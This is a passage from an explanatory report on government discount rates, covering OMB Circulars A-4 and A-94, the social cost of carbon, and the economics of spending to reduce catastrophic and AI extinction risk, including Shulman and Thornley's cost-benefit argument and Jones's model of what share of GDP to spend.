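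Pizer's objection is harder to answer. A 2% rate suits benefits that analysts have already adjusted for risk, but few agencies know how to make that adjustment. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, expected most agencies to use the default rate without making it. They would then overvalue rules whose benefits rise and fall with the economy, and undervalue rules whose benefits come mainly in a disaster.

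Dudley, a former head of OIRA, also thought a single low rate would look like a choice "designed to achieve this administration's policy preferences", and that the next administration would have less reason to keep it. But Dudley conceded that OMB had reached 1.7% by applying the 2003 method to newer data. Keeping 3% would have meant either changing the method or ignoring its result.

The schedule of declining long-run rates drew less criticism. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) accepted that the literature gave some support for declining rates but objected that OMB had barely justified its particular schedule. The schedule's shape depends heavily on how far the modeller lets interest rates drift.

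OMB published a long reply to the reviewers and the public alongside the final text. Its main concession was the new inflation measure, which raised the rate from 1.7% to 2%. Some reviewers had suggested 2%, though mostly for other reasons. OMB also added guidance on adjusting the rate for risk. It kept a single default rate but promised to update it every three years, in response to criticism that the number would go out of date. Viscusi considered the increase to 2% the only important change.

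### The return to the 2003 text

The 2023 version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which instructed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the September 2003 version. OMB did so in February. The 2% rate therefore applied to proposed rules for about eleven months and to many final rules for only a few weeks.

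Agencies took time to change their rates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a tool called COBRA for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air. On 30 September 2025, the EPA changed its instructions for the tool to require discount rates of 3% and 7%, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that tracks changes to federal websites. The software still used 2% by default, so users had to enter the new rates by hand.

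EDGI also reported a legal objection. The Regulatory Right-to-Know Act requires independent peer review of OMB's guidelines on measuring costs and benefits, but OMB reinstated the old text without any. Nearly ten months after the order, it had not asked for peer review or public comment. The government could answer that the 2003 text went through both before OMB first issued it. It is questionable whether a review from 2003 can justify reissuing the same numbers in 2025, especially as the bond data behind the 3% rate no longer support it. No court is known to have ruled on the point.

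A court could still review the rates in a challenge to an individual regulation. Viscusi warned OMB in 2023 that courts might overturn an agency's analysis if it cited OMB's guidance without economic evidence for the rate. That warning was about the new 2% rate, but it applies equally to an agency that now defends 3% or 7% only by citing the circular.

The 2003 text has no known successor, and agencies still discount the effects of regulations at 3% and 7%, with the option of a lower rate for effects on later generations. It is less clear which rate applies to federal spending, because the executive order named only A-4. The version of A-94 in force before 2023 dated from 1992 and set a standard rate of 7% for public investment. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) referred agencies to a copy of the circular without specifying whether it was the 1992 or the 2023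 version. A project's benefits in 30 years are worth three times as much under the 2023 version.

Vought's memorandum contains discount rates that are separate from the government's social discount rate, though easily mistaken for it. They are forecasts of what the government will pay to borrow, which OMB publishes every year in Appendix C of A-94. Agencies use them to decide whether to lease or buy a building, or to find the cheapest way of reaching a fixed goal. The memorandum expressly excludes using them for regulatory analysis or the cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

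| | Covers | Real rate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-4 (2003) | Regulations | 3% and 7%, with an optional lower rate | In force |
| A-4 (2023) | Regulations | 2.0%, falling to 1.1% | Revoked |
| A-94 (1992) | Federal spending | 7% | Unconfirmed |
| A-94 (2023) | Federal spending | 3.1% | Unconfirmed |
| A-94 Appendix C (2026) | Leases and cost-effectiveness only | 1.1% to 2.0%, depending on the term | In force |

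### The social cost of carbon

To value emissions cuts in climate rules, agencies have used the social cost of carbon, the present value of all future damage from one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Much of that damage comes after 2100, so the estimate is unusually sensitive to the discount rate. The table shows official estimates for a ton emitted in 2020, in dollars from slightly different years.

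| | Harm counted | Discount rate | Damage per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration, 2017–2020 | United States only | 7% | about $1 |
| | United States only | 3% | about $7 |
| Biden administration's interim figure, 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| EPA, 2023 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $120 |
| | Worldwide | 2.0% | $190 |
| | Worldwide | 1.5% | $340 |

Discounting explains only part of the gap between $1 and $190. The 2021 figure of $51 and the earlier figures came from the same climate-economy models, so the $7 estimate is lower at the same 3% rate because it counts only harm within the United States. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% cut the estimate by roughly another factor of seven. The EPA's 2023 figures differ from the earlier ones because they use both lower rates and newer models of the climate and its damages. The three EPA figures differ from one another only because of the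 discount rate, and lowering it from 2.5% to 1.5% nearly triples the estimate.

The EPA used its three rates as starting points and let each vary with economic growth through the Ramsey rule. For the 2% case it set δ at 0.2% and μ at 1.24, almost the same μ that Freeman and Groom later proposed for Britain.

Federal policy has since moved away from using any such figure. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the government's shared estimates and withdrew its work. In May 2025 OMB told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it, and even then to do only what the law required. No later change to that policy is known. When an agency following it leaves climate damage out of its calculation, there is no damage to discount, so the choice between 2% and 7% no longer affects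 how the agency values the climate.

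## How much do official rates shrink a future catastrophe?

The table gives the discount factor under each regime for a harm 10, 30 or 100 years away. The last column adds up the discount factors for a benefit that arrives every year for a century, so "14 years" means a century of benefits counts as much as 14 undiscounted years of them.

| Regime | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years | A century of constant benefit counts as |
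|---|---|---|---|---|
| US higher rate (7%) | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 14 years |
| UK before October 2026 (3.5%, falling to 2.5%) | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.051 | 29 years |
| US lower rate (3%) | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.052 | 32 years |
| UK review's standard schedule (3%, falling to 2.25%) | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.078 | 33 years |
| US 2023 rate, now revoked (2%, held constant) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 43 years |
| UK review's social insurance schedule (1.5%, falling to 0.75%) | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 56 years |

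An AI catastrophe ten years from now would keep at least 70% of its weight under every regime except the 7% rate, which would leave about half. At 20 years it would keep at least half, except at 7%, which would leave a quarter. Discounting shrinks the later part of the loss, the generations who would never live, much more. Under the old UK schedule, a century of constant benefit counts as about 29 years of undiscounted benefit, and 18 of those come from the first 30 years. At a constant 3%, a benefit that continued forever would count as only 33 years' worth.

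### What a small cut in risk is worth

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government should spend far more on preventing disasters even if it cares only about its present citizens. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade.

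They propose a ten-year programme of vaccine research, pathogen monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety work, costing less than $400 billion. They assume that it would cut the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is standard cost-benefit analysis:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the programme saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
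2. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life, which it infers from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, is $7 million. That makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, its present value at 7% is $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

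The programme therefore passes a cost-benefit test at the highest official rate, and would pass at any rate up to about 12%. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point cut is more realistic. With that cut, a 3% rate and the Department's main value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

Counting later generations increases the value of reducing the risk. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone ten years from now, another 330 million Americans would otherwise be born every 30 years, and the government values each of their lives at the same $7 million. The next table shows what a 0.1-percentage-point cut in that risk is worth today.

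| Discount rate | People alive when it would strike | Later generations, over the next 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.3 trillion | $76 trillion |
| 2% | $1.9 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 3% | $1.7 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 7% | $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion |

Raising the discount rate from 0% to 7% halves the first figure and divides the second by more than 400. Whether the second column should count is a separate moral question. Many people deny that it is a loss for someone never to be born, which is one reason Shulman and Thornley avoid relying on such losses.

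Their estimate of the programme's effect is the weakest part of the argument. At a 3% discount rate, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.04 percentage points, and at 7% by about 0.06. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the true effect, which could be 0.01 points or 0.5. Commenting on the online version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, one reader objected that analysts usually distrust speculative figures that drive a large spending decision. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem, but replied that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

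The same commenter pointed out that some parts of the programme must work less well than others, so if the whole package only just passes, some parts will fail. Thornley accepted this but thought each part would plausibly pass on less cautious assumptions. The commenter also calculated that the programme would fail in Britain by a factor of about 25, because Britain has a fifth of America's population and values a life at about £2 million. This overstates the gap, because the main calculation valued a life at $7 million rather than $11.8 million, but the objection holds. At the new UK rate of 3%, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about £55 billion to Britain, against a cost of roughly £300 billion. Britain would need other countries to share the cost, as Thornley suggested, even at a lower discount rate.

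Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. Paying to avert one large disaster leaves people with less to spend, so paying to avert the next reduces their welfare more.

### How much of national income to spend on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how large the budget should be rather than whether one programme passes. In this model, people face a single 1% chance of extinction from AI at the end of a decade. Each year until then, they divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

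s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million, about 180 times a year's consumption per person. If effectiveness is 0.01, a low guess, the formula gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP a year.

Jones's fuller calculation assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years if only people now alive count. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises the share to 29.5%. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

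These results barely depend on official discount rates. Jones discounts the value of surviving by 1% a year over the decade. Raising this rate to 7% in the same equation lowers the optimal share of GDP to spend from 15.8% to about 10%. The assumptions about risk and effectiveness matter much more, and there is little evidence for either. The optimal share falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective. When Jones drew the uncertain values at random 10 million times, the optimal share averaged 8.1% but was zero in 33% of the runs. Jones chose the ranges for these values, so the percentages describe the model's behavior, not the probability that spending is worthwhile.

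### Pure time preference and growth

The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued against pure time preference in a 1992 essay, *Against the Social Discount Rate*. They accepted that future benefits are often less certain, that money can earn a return, and that later people may be richer. But each of these reasons for discounting applies only in some cases, so an analyst should count it where it applies. None of them makes a death matter less because it happens later. At 3% a year, one death today counts for more than a thousand deaths 234 years from now, and it is hard to find a moral reason for that.

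The argument for setting δ to zero is convincing, but accepting it would change official figures less than one might expect, because δ is only 0.5% in the UK formula. If δ were zero throughout the review's standard schedule, a harm in 100 years would have a weight of about 0.13 instead of 0.078. Most of the shrinkage comes from the allowances for growth and risk.

Ord objected to the growth term, μg, in *The Precipice* (2020). An extra pound may do less for a richer person, but a catastrophe can kill people, and there is no reason to think a life is worth less to someone with a higher income. The UK Treasury long accepted this reasoning for health, which it discounted at 1.5%. At a constant 1.5%, a harm 100 years away has 0.23 times the weight of the same harm today.

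Analysts can answer Ord's objection without changing the rate by letting the money value of a life rise with income, as Freeman and Groom proposed for health. If that value rises by 1.5% a year in the example above, later generations are worth $3.6 trillion at a 3% rate instead of $1.2 trillion. An analyst who holds the value of a life fixed and applies the full discount rate discounts future lives as if they were money. The growth term is appropriate for a disaster that mainly destroys property.

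### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

Someone who rejects pure time preference may still discount for the risk of extinction, as Stern did, but the result depends heavily on the assumed risk. Humanity's chance of surviving a century is about 90% if the risk is 0.1% a year, as Stern assumed, and about 37% if it is 1% a year.

A constant yearly risk also gives strange results over long periods. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Stern's 0.1% implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. That would be right if the risk never changed. The risk of nuclear war may be roughly constant, but the danger from superintelligent AI may be concentrated in the period when people first build it, and much of it may be gone if humanity gets through that period. An analyst who spreads a 10% risk from AI over a century and then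 continues the same yearly rate forever counts a single danger many times.

A fixed rate also treats the danger as something policy cannot change. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that this can become self-defeating. In their model, parents who care about their children can offset their own mortality by having descendants, but not human extinction. A higher perceived risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner allow that people may still support a measure they believe will lower the risk.

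That exception covers most of the spending at issue here. Suppose the yearly risk is M and nothing else reduces the value of the future. The expected future is then 1/M years, or 100 years at 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. Removing all of the risk for a single year adds M × 1/M, or one year, whatever the value of M. Halving the risk permanently doubles the expected future. The paradox does apply to a measure that cuts the risk once by a fixed amount. A single 0.1-point cut adds a tenth of a year when the background risk is 1%, and a full year when it is 0.1%. But large cuts may be easier to find when the risk is high, so a higher risk does not by itself make prevention a worse investment. To capture these gains, an analyst has to compare survival with and without the policy, because using one discount rate for both cases leaves out the main benefit.

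### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman's "dismal theorem", published in 2009, threatens cost-benefit analysis at any discount rate. Suppose there is a small chance of a disaster that cuts consumption to a tenth of its present level, a chance ten times smaller of one that cuts it to a hundredth, and so on without end. If μ is 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra pound a hundred times more valuable. The expected value of a guaranteed future pound is then infinite, because each worse disaster adds ten times as much to it as the last. Discounting does not help, because any fraction of an infinite value is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything they have to pass a little on.

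The result holds only if the probabilities of extreme disasters fall slowly as severity increases, and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as people approach destitution. Nordhaus replied that these are special conditions, and that a society can learn about a danger and act before the worst happens. He tested the second point in a climate model. According to the journalist Ronald Bailey's summary, quoted by Econlib (2016), humanity had eighty years to eliminate emissions even with every physical and damage setting at an extreme value. This is less reassuring for a fast-moving disaster such as an engineered pandemic, which might leave only weeks to respond.

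Bailey also asked why nobody applies the theorem to the chance that a bad government policy will wreck civilisation. If the theorem justifies unlimited spending against both a remote danger and the dangers of its remedy, it gives no guidance. Weitzman accepted that an analyst must put some limit on the worst loss, and that the answer would then depend heavily on that limit. Shulman and Thornley set such a limit by valuing a life at $7 million, and Jones does so at $10 million. The theorem still shows that the value placed on a life and the probability of the worst cases can matter more than the discount rate.

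### What discounting protects against

Investment returns cannot compensate anyone for extinction, but opportunity cost still affects when to spend on preventing it. If a danger could not arise before 2100, £1 billion invested at 3% would grow to about £9 billion by then, so preparing now makes sense only if early work is about nine times as effective per pound as later work. Some early work, such as research that takes decades, may be that effective. If a danger is expected within ten years, waiting gains little.

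The other argument concerns how much a government may ask of people today. Without discounting, the 0.1-point cut in the example is worth about $78 trillion, nearly three years of US output, and a longer future would raise the figure without limit. Shulman and Thornley say a government that acted on such values might cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed colonies, whose residents would train to restart civilisation, and payments to researchers who stay away from slightly risky technologies. They think no democracy would keep such a policy for long.

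The risk of extreme demands on people today is a good reason to limit their sacrifice but a poor reason to discount, because a discount rate high enough to prevent those demands also shrinks distant harms that would be cheap to avoid. Shulman and Thornley would prefer to set the limit by what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. A contribution of $5 a year per American would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges for survivors of a catastrophe.

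### How AI could move the rate

AI could also change the discount rate. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates would rise if investors expected either explosive growth or extinction, because people save less when they expect to be much richer or to die before they can spend the money. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca modelled an economy that grows by 30% a year after AI takes over most work, and found an interest rate of about 35%.

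Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors lowers the risk-free rate, so Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from it to account for rare disasters. Fast growth might also lower the rate if the gains are shared unevenly. In a later model by Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

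Market evidence so far does not show AI pushing rates up. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bond yields around the dates of 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this means investors came to expect slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. But yields could also fall if AI enriches wealthy households that buy safe bonds, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

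Many US estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. AI news does not explain the rise, because the four measures in Christensen and Rudebusch's (2026) *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate by increasing investment, while the views of the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, imply a lower rate.

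A government that derives its discount rate from the Ramsey rule would raise it when expected growth rose, whatever happened in bond markets. With the UK review's μ of 1.25, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds 1.25 points to the rate. If the money value of a life rose in line with incomes, that would offset four-fifths of the increase for policies that save lives. The full increase would apply only to benefits whose money value stayed fixed, which might include faster journeys or cheaper energy.
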